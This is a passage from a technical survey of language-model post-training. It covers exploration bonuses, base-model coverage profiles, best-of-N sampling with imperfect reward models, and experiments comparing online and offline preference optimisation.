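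Xie and colleagues compared XPO with iterative DPO over three rounds, starting from a Llama-3-8B model without preference tuning. After the third round, the XPO model scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the DPO model scored 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. On grade-school mathematics problems, the starting model scored 73.5%, the XPO model 76.0% and the DPO model 72.9%.

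This is weak evidence for deliberate exploration. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change the chat results by three or four points, which is more than the differences they found. In their implementation, they also drew both responses from the current policy, although they say this can prevent adequate exploration in general. They set $\alpha$ to zero in the last round. Two other groups, Cen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, proposed similar bonuses at about the same time and also reported benefits.

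XPO's guarantee also assumes that training finds the minimum of its loss. The exploration term makes the loss non-convex even for log-linear policies, and minimizing it probably gets harder as $\beta$ falls. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) therefore counts labels and generated responses separately. Its SpannerSampling algorithm first generates many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests reward labels only for pairs whose feature difference points in a direction that earlier pairs hardly cover. The number of labeled pairs depends on the number of features, not on how many responses the model generates.

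The algorithm then repeatedly fits a linear reward to its labels and explores with a reweighted version of the reference policy. It does not use the estimated reward where the features are still poorly covered. To sample from the reweighted policy, it generates responses from the reference policy and keeps each one with a probability that rises with its estimated reward.

For log-linear policies, the number of labels grows only polynomially with $1/\beta$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of features, and does not depend on how well the reference policy covers the optimal one. The number of generated responses, however, is proportional to the largest density ratio between the two policies. Foster and colleagues prove that such a dependence is unavoidable for algorithms that can obtain responses only by sampling from the model. Exploration can thus reduce the number of labels needed, but the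 learner still has to generate good responses before they can be labeled.

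## How much coverage the base model supplies

Tuning starts from a base model, which usually also serves as the reference policy. The number of responses a learner must generate to find a good one depends on this model. If the base model gives a good response with probability $p$, the learner needs $1/p$ attempts on average to find one. The chance that $N$ attempts include at least one good response is $1-(1-p)^N$. For small $p$, this chance is about 63% at $N = 1/p$ and 95% at $N = 3/p$, which are 100 and 300 attempts when $p$ is 1%.

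Suppose instead that $p = 10^{-6}$. A dataset of 10,000 pairs from this model has only a 2% chance of containing a good response. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples has the same problem, because if all the sampled responses to a prompt earn zero reward, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

Accuracy on a single attempt is a poor guide to this kind of coverage. Suppose one model solves every problem 25% of the time, while another solves half the problems 50% of the time and never solves the rest. Both succeed on 25% of single attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the first solves 99% of the problems at least once and the second solves 50%. The share of problems solved at least once in $N$ attempts is called pass@$N$. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore argues for measuring a base model's wider distribution of responses as well as its first attempts.

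### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of coverage that depends on the number of attempts. For a target policy $\pi$, such as one that solves the task, the coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi) = \Pr_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \ge N\Big].$$

This is the share of the target's responses that the base model gives at most $1/N$ times as often as the target does. Smaller values mean better coverage. Take a prompt to which the target gives three responses, while the base model spends most of its probability on others:

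| Response | Target | Base model | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.3 | 3 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.003 | 30 |
| C | 0.01 | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{10}$ |

The maximum density ratio is $10^{10}$ and the second moment is about $10^8$, both because of response C, which the target gives only 1% of the time. The coverage profile is 0.1 at $N = 10$ and 0.01 at $N = 100$. If the base model never gave C, the first two measures would be infinite, but the profile at $N = 100$ would still be 0.01.

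The profile determines how well best-of-$N$ sampling can work. This method draws several responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose that an exact checker gives each response a reward of 0 or 1. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) restates a result of Chen and colleagues that $2N\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples are enough to come within $\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi)+\varepsilon$ of the target's reward, provided that $\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi)\le 1/2$. In the example, about 920 samples guarantee a reward at most 0.02 below the target's. Some tasks require roughly this many samples.

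The guarantee must hold whichever responses are rewarded, so it can be pessimistic. If A, B and C are all correct, the base model gives a correct response 30% of the time, and a dozen samples are all wrong only about 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues also define a profile over final answers, which can be smaller when many derivations lead to the same answer.

### Why cross-entropy can mislead

Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, the average of $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the training text. If $\mu$ is the distribution of that text, cross-entropy equals $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. The KL divergence is the mean of $\log(\mu/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the text, whereas $\mathrm{Cov}_N(\mu)$ is the probability that this logarithm is at least $\log N$. The mean limits the tail:

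$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\mu) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\log N - 1}\qquad\text{for } N > e.$$

If the target in the table replaces $\mu$, the KL divergence is 1.5 nats and the bound at $N = 100$ is 0.42, while the true value is 0.01. The bound is useless for long responses because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10 nats, and $N$ must reach $e^{101}$ before the bound falls to 0.1.

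Rare responses can make the KL divergence infinite with little effect on coverage. Suppose one of two possible responses makes up 0.1% of the text, and a model estimates its frequency from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the rarer response never appears among them, in which case the best-fitting model gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001 for every $N \ge 2$.

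Cross-entropy can even improve while coverage gets worse. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the graphs, the training data followed one rule for choosing between valid paths, and in the other 10% they followed the opposite rule. Telling the two kinds of graph apart was too difficult for the model. If it cannot tell them apart at all, two ways of dividing its probability between the rules' paths compare as follows:

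| Probability on the common and rare rules' paths | Cross-entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

The trained models' KL divergence also fell throughout training, while their coverage profile was best partway through and then deteriorated. For large $N$, the coverage profile predicted pass@$N$ better than the KL divergence did. Chen and colleagues designed the task to create this conflict, so the experiment does not show how often it arises in ordinary pre-training.

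### What next-token training guarantees

Training on next-token prediction can nevertheless produce good coverage even when cross-entropy is high. Chen and colleagues prove this for the model with the highest likelihood in a class that contains $\mu$. With $n$ training examples, $N \ge 8$ and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\mu) \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\Big\{\frac{\log\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\Big\} + \frac{\log\mathcal{N}(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

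Here $\mathcal{N}(\alpha)$ is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within $\alpha$ in the log-probability of every response, and $c$ is a constant. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows. The second term needs only a rough approximation, because $c\log N$ is large.

Neither term depends explicitly on response length or on the largest density ratio. For log-linear models that generate one token at a time, the bound depends on length only logarithmically. By contrast, the KL divergence can be at least $H/(4n)$ for responses of $H$ tokens, even when the model has a single parameter.

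The proof relies on the fact that logarithmic loss heavily penalizes poor coverage. Suppose a model has $\mathrm{Cov}_N(\mu) = 0.01$ at $N = 1{,}000$. Out of 10,000 training examples, the model gives about 100 responses at most a thousandth of their true probability. Each of these lowers its log-likelihood relative to the true distribution by at least $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9, for a total of about 690. On the other examples, the model's log-likelihood can exceed that of the true distribution only by chance, and the size of the model class limits that gain. With enough data, a model with poor coverage therefore cannot have the highest likelihood.

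In a second graph experiment, the number of intermediate layers rose from 8 to 24. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. A fixed 6% of the graphs were too hard to learn, which added to the divergence but didn't worsen the profile.

Training may not find the model with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent can give coverage that worsens in proportion to response length, and that normalising the gradients removes this dependence. They suggest, without proof, that the widely used optimiser Adam may have a similar benefit.

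The training text also limits the base model's coverage. If the text contains a correct response 10% of the time and $\mathrm{Cov}_{N/10}(\mu) = \varepsilon$, best-of-$N$ may still lose about $10\varepsilon$.

Nobody can compute the profile for an ordinary language model, because the true probabilities $\mu(y\mid x)$ are unknown. To choose between checkpoints, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament on held-out text. It compares each checkpoint with every rival, counting how often the rival gives the recorded response at least $N$ times as much probability, and selects the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the first graph experiment, this picked better models for pass@$N$ than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence did.

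### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model

Most prompts have no exact checker, so best-of-$N$ has to rely on a reward model, often one fitted to preferences. Errors on rare responses can then do great harm. Suppose the base model gives three kinds of response to a prompt:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
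| Flawed | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.001. The average true reward is 0.54 for a single sample, 0.75 for best-of-10 and 0.86 for best-of-40, but it falls to 0.33 for best-of-1,000. A batch of 1,000 contains a flawed response 63% of the time, and the reward model always scores it highest.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound that contains both effects. Let rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and let $\epsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error over the base model's responses to the prompt. For any comparison policy $\pi$ whose density ratio has second moment $C_2(\pi)$, and for large enough $N$, the policy $\hat\pi_N$ that best-of-$N$ produces satisfies

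$$V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi_N) \lesssim \frac{R\,C_2(\pi)\log(R/\epsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\epsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the risk that none of the $N$ responses is as good as those of the comparison policy. The second follows from the error-translation lemma, because best-of-$N$ returns one of its $N$ draws and so its density ratio to the base model is at most $N$. The best choice of $N$ is of order $(R\,C_2(\pi)\log(R/\epsilon)/\epsilon)^{2/3}$, which gives a loss of order $(R\,C_2(\pi)\,\epsilon^2\log(R/\epsilon))^{1/3}$.

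A better method can achieve a lower loss than best-of-$N$ with the same reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C_2\epsilon^2}$ for all problems with a second moment of up to $C_2 \ge 16$. This bound is linear in $\epsilon$, but best-of-$N$ has a loss of about $\epsilon^{2/3}$ on some well-covered problems, whatever $N$ is. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss at $\epsilon = 0.001$ is 0.01 for best-of-$N$ and 0.001 for the best possible method. The gap nearly disappears when the comparison policy's maximum density ratio, $C$, is small. Best-of-$N$ with $N \approx C\log(R/\epsilon)$ has a loss of order $\sqrt{C\epsilon^2\log(R/\epsilon)}$.

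Their alternative applies the chi-squared penalty of χPO when generating responses instead of during training. It gives each response a weight of

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

and uses $N$ samples to choose $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. It then accepts or rejects further samples so that each response appears in proportion to its weight times its base probability. The density ratio stays below about $R/\beta$ however many samples it draws. In the example with the flawed response, $\beta = 0.01$ gives an average true reward of 0.88 for any sufficiently large $N$. The best $\beta$, which users again rarely know, achieves a loss of order $\sqrt{C_2(\pi)\,\epsilon^2}$.

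Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with several base models. As $N$ grew, the accuracy of best-of-$N$ rose and then fell, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. The pessimistic method's accuracy levelled off instead.

### Coverage as a computational limit

Best-of-$N$ always samples from the base model, but even a learner that updates its policy must first find a good response. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of responses the learner must generate, for the KL-penalised objective $J$ and log-linear policies with $d$ features. The learner discovers a response's features only by sampling it.

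The learner can have weak or strong access to the model. With weak access, it can sample only from the reference policy. With strong access, it can sample from any policy in the log-linear class. The lower bound holds even with strong access, and the SpannerSampling algorithm needs only weak access.

Let $C^*$ limit the optimal policy's largest density ratio to the reference policy, and let rewards for the same prompt differ by at most 1. A learner that succeeds on every such problem must either request rewards for a number of responses equal to at least an eighth of all possible responses, or draw at least a constant times

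$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ C^*\big\}$$

samples. The first option is hopeless for text. In the proof, a single prompt has one hidden good response. The learner can draw about $C^*$ samples from the reference policy until the response appears, or search for parameters that make it likely. In many dimensions almost every guess at the parameters points in the wrong direction, which accounts for the first exponential.

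With $\beta = 0.05$ and 8,000 features, both exponentials are about 22,000, so the bound stops growing once $C^*$ passes that value. The bound does not apply to learners with another source of good responses, such as human-written solutions, or to neural networks whose features change during training.

Exploring one token at a time can also reduce the computation needed. Foster and colleagues prove that the relevant density ratio is then for a single token rather than the whole response, provided that a log-linear model that generates text token by token can represent the optimal policy. In the earlier example of a 200-token response, that ratio is 1.1 instead of $2\times10^8$.

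*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when rewards depend only on final outcomes, any post-training algorithm may need exponentially many reward queries in the worst case to improve much on the base model.

### Measurements on recent base models

Researchers usually measure base-model coverage by pass@$N$ on problems with checkable answers. They have no comparable way to count good responses to open-ended prompts, which make up much preference data.

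*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, at least once in 1,024 attempts. For the other seven, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%, since at that rate 1,024 attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time. The count may overstate how many questions the model can solve by valid reasoning, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

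Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's count to 25 but lowered that of a Gemma model from 20 to 18. Changes this small could be partly due to chance. On 377 programming problems, the Qwen base model solved 238 at least once, and a version trained on mathematics and code solved 228. The trained version solved 12 problems that the base model had missed and missed 22 that the base model had solved, although success on single attempts rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found a similar trade-off on tasks for AI agents. Post-trained models did better on one attempt, but base models overtook them with enough attempts, and larger base models needed fewer attempts to do so. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* points out that good coverage at the start of training may not last, because the learner samples from a policy that keeps changing.

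Initial coverage seems to help predict the result of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that pre-training checkpoints with higher pass@$k$ before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@$k$ afterwards. The same pattern would appear if some checkpoints were better in every respect, so experiments that change coverage deliberately are more informative.

Malladi and colleagues changed the supervised fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning so that it skips the examples on which the model has already improved most. With OLMo-3 7B, this raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and test, while pass@1 (single-attempt accuracy) showed small or mixed changes. After the same reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned this way had higher pass@1 than the model with unmodified fine-tuning in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In one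 comparison, on a programming test, it started behind, at 51.4% against 53.0%, and finished ahead, at 73.5% against 69.6%, so choosing the starting model by pass@1 would have led to the worse result.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, controlled the initial probability more directly. They rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation, and compared the original models with versions that had first practised the quotation. The table gives the probability of producing it before and after reinforcement learning:

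| Model | Original model | After practice on the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

The results are consistent with sampling probabilities, but they do not establish a threshold that holds for every task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at a 3.9% success rate on one AIME problem, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate on the quotation, but reached only 10.2% with rewards for correct final answers alone.

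Partial credit for intermediate steps raised that figure to 92.2%. The model then only had to produce the next useful step often enough, rather than a complete solution. But a version that Clay and colleagues had first trained to avoid the correct answer never solved the problem, even though it earned more credit for its steps.

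## Experimental tests of the coverage explanation

Online methods, which sample from the model during training, usually do better than offline methods, which learn from fixed preference pairs. Coverage could explain this, because an online learner keeps training on responses like those it currently produces, while an offline learner's responses become less like its training data. If this is the main reason, widening the fixed dataset should narrow the gap, and an offline learner trained on the online learner's responses should perform nearly as well.

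Both predictions concern the contents of the dataset. RLHF also applies a reverse-KL penalty to samples the model generates during training, which DPO lacks even with better data. Song and colleagues tested that penalty separately in their HyPO experiments, and it closed only part of the gap to PPO.

### Training offline on an online learner's responses

The most direct test of the data is an early one by Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained T5X language models with 770 million parameters on four public preference datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth, first to relabel all the pairs and later to judge the trained policies.

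The offline learner trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online learner trained on its own responses. A smaller preference model, trained on the same pairs, labelled those responses, so the online learner received no new information about the ground truth. Both learners used the IPO loss and started from the same model.

For both the online and offline learners, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal reverse KL divergence from that model. The online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers tuned the learning rate, penalty and training length only for the offline learner.

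They then saved every pair that the online run had produced. An offline run on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Shuffling the pairs leaves the prompts, responses and labels unchanged, but offline training on the shuffled pairs did little better than on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm as long as the data still roughly matched the current policy, but heavier shuffling lowered performance.

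The shuffled data cover the online learner's later policies well. The standard run has 4,000 steps with equal batches, so the last 400 policies supply a tenth of the data, and the density ratio of their average to the whole dataset is at most 10. Good coverage of a strong policy was not enough for IPO, which is consistent with the theorem that losses like IPO's can fail without global coverage. But the theorem does not explain why order matters. A fixed dataset has the same loss and the same best policy in any order, so the effect of order must come from how training proceeds.

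### Which preference data help

Low-quality responses in the dataset could also limit offline learning. To test this, Tang and colleagues replaced the dataset with pairs of responses from the final online policy, labelled by the ground-truth model. These responses had high win rates, but offline training on them produced a model only slightly better than the starting one.

Data from a strong policy may cover the starting model badly, so this further evidence against the coverage explanation may be weaker than it seems. If the final policy gives a kind of response a thousandth as often as the starting model does, the density ratio for that response is 1,000 at the start of training. The comparisons then provide little information about what the learner currently produces.

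Other datasets in the study support this interpretation. Pairing a response from the starting model with one from the online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairing responses from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps. The original pairs, whose responses had been used to fine-tune the starting model, were also hard to improve on. For offline training, closeness to the starting model mattered more than the quality of the responses or the contrast within a pair.

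A policy's accuracy at ranking the recorded pairs was a poor predictor of the quality of its new responses. Offline policies, used as classifiers through their implicit reward, ranked up to about 70% of the pairs correctly. Online policies stayed near 50%, although they wrote better responses. The separate preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data.

The result of the shuffling test also depended on the loss. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary supervised training on the preferred response in each pair, offline training on the shuffled data matched online training. A supervised loss raises the probability of recorded responses, whereas IPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and shift it to other responses. Data coverage may therefore be sufficient only when the loss also keeps the policy near the data.

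As the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and offline training on the shuffled data shrank on two of three datasets. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly. Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage may explain more of the gap between online and offline training for larger models. Their negative result at 770 million parameters may therefore not apply to current models.

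### Responses outside the data

Another early study, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), uses both small teaching examples and full-scale language models. It classifies on-policy sampling and "negative gradients", which lower the probability of rejected responses, as mode-seeking methods. These methods concentrate probability on some high-reward responses instead of spreading it to match the whole dataset.

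According to Tang and colleagues, the study also found cases where online training had no clear advantage, such as when the reward model's highest scores fell within the offline data. The coverage explanation predicts this, because the learner then does not need to go beyond its data.

On-policy pairs can also be more useful for a simpler reason, which is that lowering the odds of a response has more effect when the model gives that response often. Suppose each response has its own softmax parameter and a training step halves the odds of a rejected response. If the model gives that response 30% of the time, its probability falls to about 18%, which leaves 12 percentage points for other responses. If the model gives it once in a million attempts, the step changes almost nothing. This could help explain the effect of shuffling, which trains the learner on many responses when it would hardly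 ever give them.

In the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, DPO shifted probability to responses missing from the preference pairs, while PPO did not. But the two methods differ in their loss and their use of a reward model, as well as in where their responses come from, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of coverage.

### Rewards that are simpler than policies

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) propose a rival explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They start from the fact that sampling from a policy creates no new human judgements. If a reward model has learned from the same preference pairs as DPO, its labels for new responses add no information about what people prefer.

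RLHF and DPO provably return the same policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training is exact. When training uses a reference policy, the policy class must also contain the best-fitting of all possible policies. The result holds regardless of what the data cover. It does not contradict the separation theorem, because in that theorem the two methods search different sets of policies.

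Their explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, it is easy to check whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to know which way to go from every square. The same difference appears in the formula for the optimal policy. With $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy, the probability of the next token $a$ after text $s$ satisfies

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \sum_{y\ \text{starting with}\ (s,a)} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

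A reward model scores one finished response, but each next-token probability depends on every possible completion. DPO has to learn these probabilities from the preference pairs. RLHF learns the reward from the pairs and then computes the policy without further human data.

If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will tend to be simple. The second stage then returns only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, a much smaller set than the one DPO searches. If this explanation is right, online methods should lose their advantage when the reward is as complicated as the policy, or when there is enough data to determine the policy directly.

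### Online and offline DPO with the same human data

To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise forum posts. They used the DPO loss for both online and offline training. For the online version, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs chose the best and worst. The policy generated these summaries once, before the online training began. A revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the following win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three training runs per method:

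| Method | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The evaluation used 600 posts, so sampling error is about two points for a single run. Online DPO from the starting model was about six points ahead of offline DPO at both sizes. Neither version measured the reverse KL on new samples during training, so the lack of a reverse KL penalty cannot explain this gap.

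The source of the responses could still explain the gap between offline and online DPO. The original pairs came from many different policies, while the online pairs came from the model in training. In a second experiment with the 1.4B model, all the preference pairs came from the starting model, and GPT-4o labelled them. Offline DPO scored 56.8%, and online DPO from the starting model scored 58.8%. The gap fell from 6.4 points to 2.0, as the coverage explanation would predict, although the change of labeller may also have contributed.

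A further round of online training on the offline DPO model raised the win rate to 65.2%. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that the online advantage does not depend on training the reward model on more varied data. Coverage can explain why the new samples were useful, since they came from the learner's current policy. But the reward model that labeled them had been trained only on the starting model's responses, so the gain also required it to score the new responses well enough to improve the policy.

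Reward models seemed to generalise better. On held-out pairs, the 1.4B reward model assigned the correct preference a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the DPO policy's implicit reward and 0.567 for a policy trained without a reference policy. More than half of the gap between the reward model and DPO therefore came from adding the reference policy rather than from replacing the reward model with a policy. The reward model also trained at ten times the learning rate. Best-of-$N$ selection ranked the three in the same order at large $N$.

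Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at selecting summaries as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones were no better. This suggests that the reward for this task is fairly simple.

### Tasks without a simpler reward

The two explanations' predictions differ most clearly when the reward is no simpler than the policy. Swamy and colleagues tried to create such cases in two ways.

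First, they shortened the summaries to two words, which should make writing a summary about as easy as judging one. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online round raised this only to 23.2%. The result fits their account, but the coverage explanation also predicts a smaller gap between online and offline training, because shorter responses are easier to cover. If the tuned model is 1.1 times as likely as the data source to choose each token, the density ratio for a full response is about 156 at the usual limit of 53 tokens and only 1.6 at the new limit of five.

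The second test kept the usual length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden human-written summary appears in the same order in the model's summary. A model that could score summaries perfectly would have to know the hidden text, and could then write it. Offline DPO scored 0.354. An additional online round scored 0.352, and a second offline pass scored 0.358.

This is a better test because the preference pairs came from the starting model, as they did in the GPT-4o experiment where the online round gained 8.4 points. Coverage alone does not explain why one reward produced a gain and the other did not. But a reward model that is not given the human summary may also be too inaccurate to help. A test using a complicated reward that the model could still learn accurately would separate the effect of simplicity from that of accuracy.

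Two other experiments varied the amount of data. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training raised the win rate by only half a point or less, so extra samples did not seem to make training easier. An experiment in the 2025 version of the paper trained on fractions of the preference data and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. The theory predicts that the gap will eventually vanish with more data, but it showed no sign of vanishing within the available dataset. The revised version omits that experiment, and its main results show a smaller gap.

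### Models that cannot represent the right answer

Even unlimited data may not make RLHF and DPO equivalent if one of the models is too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the best solutions of the two methods according to what each model can represent:

| Reward model | Policy model | Result for the objective $J$ |
|---|---|---|
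| Contains the true reward | Contains the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Contains the true reward | Does not contain it | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Does not contain it | Contains the optimal policy | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Does not contain it | Does not contain it | Either can be better; they are equal if the classes match exactly |

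In the second case, RLHF learns the correct reward and finds the best policy that the model can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best fits the recorded preferences, which may not be the best one. Shi and colleagues give an example where online DPO cannot match RLHF, even with a sampling method designed to bring its loss close to $J$.

In the third case, fitting an inadequate reward model to the data discards information that DPO could use. This is realistic, since one early system paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. A simpler reward helps RLHF only if the reward model can represent it.

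When both models are inadequate in the same way, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO. This is plausibly because a limited model fits best where it has the most data, and online sampling concentrates the data on the responses the policy gives. So changing the data distribution can help even if it doesn't reduce random error.

Shi and colleagues also give a case where both models are adequate but RLHF needs less data. The true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and RLHF can fit a reward model with few nonzero weights. After $n$ comparisons, the reward model's estimation error is at most of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. With 10,000 features, ten of which matter, and 100,000 comparisons, these expressions are about 0.0009 and 0.1. This illustrates the claim that simple rewards are easier to learn than policies. A more practical way of estimating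 the reward has a weaker guarantee of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or about 0.03 here.

### A comparison on a newer model

Most of these experiments used models that were small or old at the time. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the model that generates responses received the latest weights. Online DPO updated this model after every training step. Offline DPO never updated it, so the responses came from the original model, as the theory assumes for DPO.

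Separate models were trained for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for general instructions, where a reward model scored the responses. The table also includes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that raises the probability of responses that score above the average for their prompt.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
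| Original model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, update every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first two columns give accuracy on mathematics problems. The others give results on chat benchmarks: length-corrected win rates judged by GPT-4 and scores judged by GPT-4o. Offline DPO improved on the original model in every case but remained well behind the online methods, even though its training pairs came from the original model.

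In mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step. Tang and colleagues similarly found that a little shuffling did not hurt performance. The responses have to stay reasonably close to the current policy, but they need not come from its latest version. Update frequency mattered more on Arena-Hard, where updating every five steps instead of every ten raised the score from 43.0 to 49.8.

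These gains are consistent with the coverage explanation, but the online runs had other advantages. Unlike in Tang's and Swamy's experiments, their labels could provide new information, because the answer checker or reward model had not been trained on the offline pairs. The instruction runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes over 1,000 prompts, so if the offline run reused responses generated beforehand, the online runs also saw many more distinct pairs. Some DPO runs updated the reference policy along with the generator, which let the policy move further from the original model.

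Lanchantin and colleagues also trained models on mathematics using online and partly online DPO with an added supervised loss on correct responses, but the added loss did not help. The probabilities of preferred responses had not fallen much in these runs, so the extra loss had little to correct.

### Estimating coverage in practice

The optimal policy of a real language model is unknown, so developers can only measure how far a tuned model has moved from its reference policy or its data, and every available measure is incomplete.

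Reverse KL is the easiest to estimate. Tang and colleagues sampled one response to each of 256 prompts and added up the KL divergences between the two models' next-token distributions. This is more stable than using only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. But density ratios can be enormous even when the KL divergence is small, and KL divergence is a poor guide to coverage if the data did not come from the reference policy.

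Researchers can estimate the coverage profile by sampling responses from the tuned model $\pi$, computing $\log(\pi/\mu)$ for each, and counting how many exceed a threshold. This requires the probabilities that the data source $\mu$ assigns to the responses, which are unavailable for human-written responses and for many public datasets.

Rare responses are also easy to miss. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the second moment of the density ratio was about $10^8$, almost entirely because of a response that the target gave 1% of the time. A sample of 100 responses from the target misses that response 37% of the time, and the estimated second moment is then only about 5. High ratios can also come from harmless changes in wording.

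Response diversity is easier to measure than coverage, for instance by the entropy of the next-token distribution, but the two are different. A model that writes random tokens has the greatest possible diversity and almost never produces a useful response. Measured diversity also depends on which model supplies the samples. In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, entropy fell sharply in all runs except offline DPO, but the offline measurement used responses from the original model, so it could not have detected a fall in the tuned model's diversity.

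With feature covariance, differently worded responses can count as similar. A developer can use a model's internal representations as features and compare how much they vary across responses to the same prompt, first for responses in the data and then for responses from the tuned policy. The result depends on whether those features capture what people value and whether they change during training.

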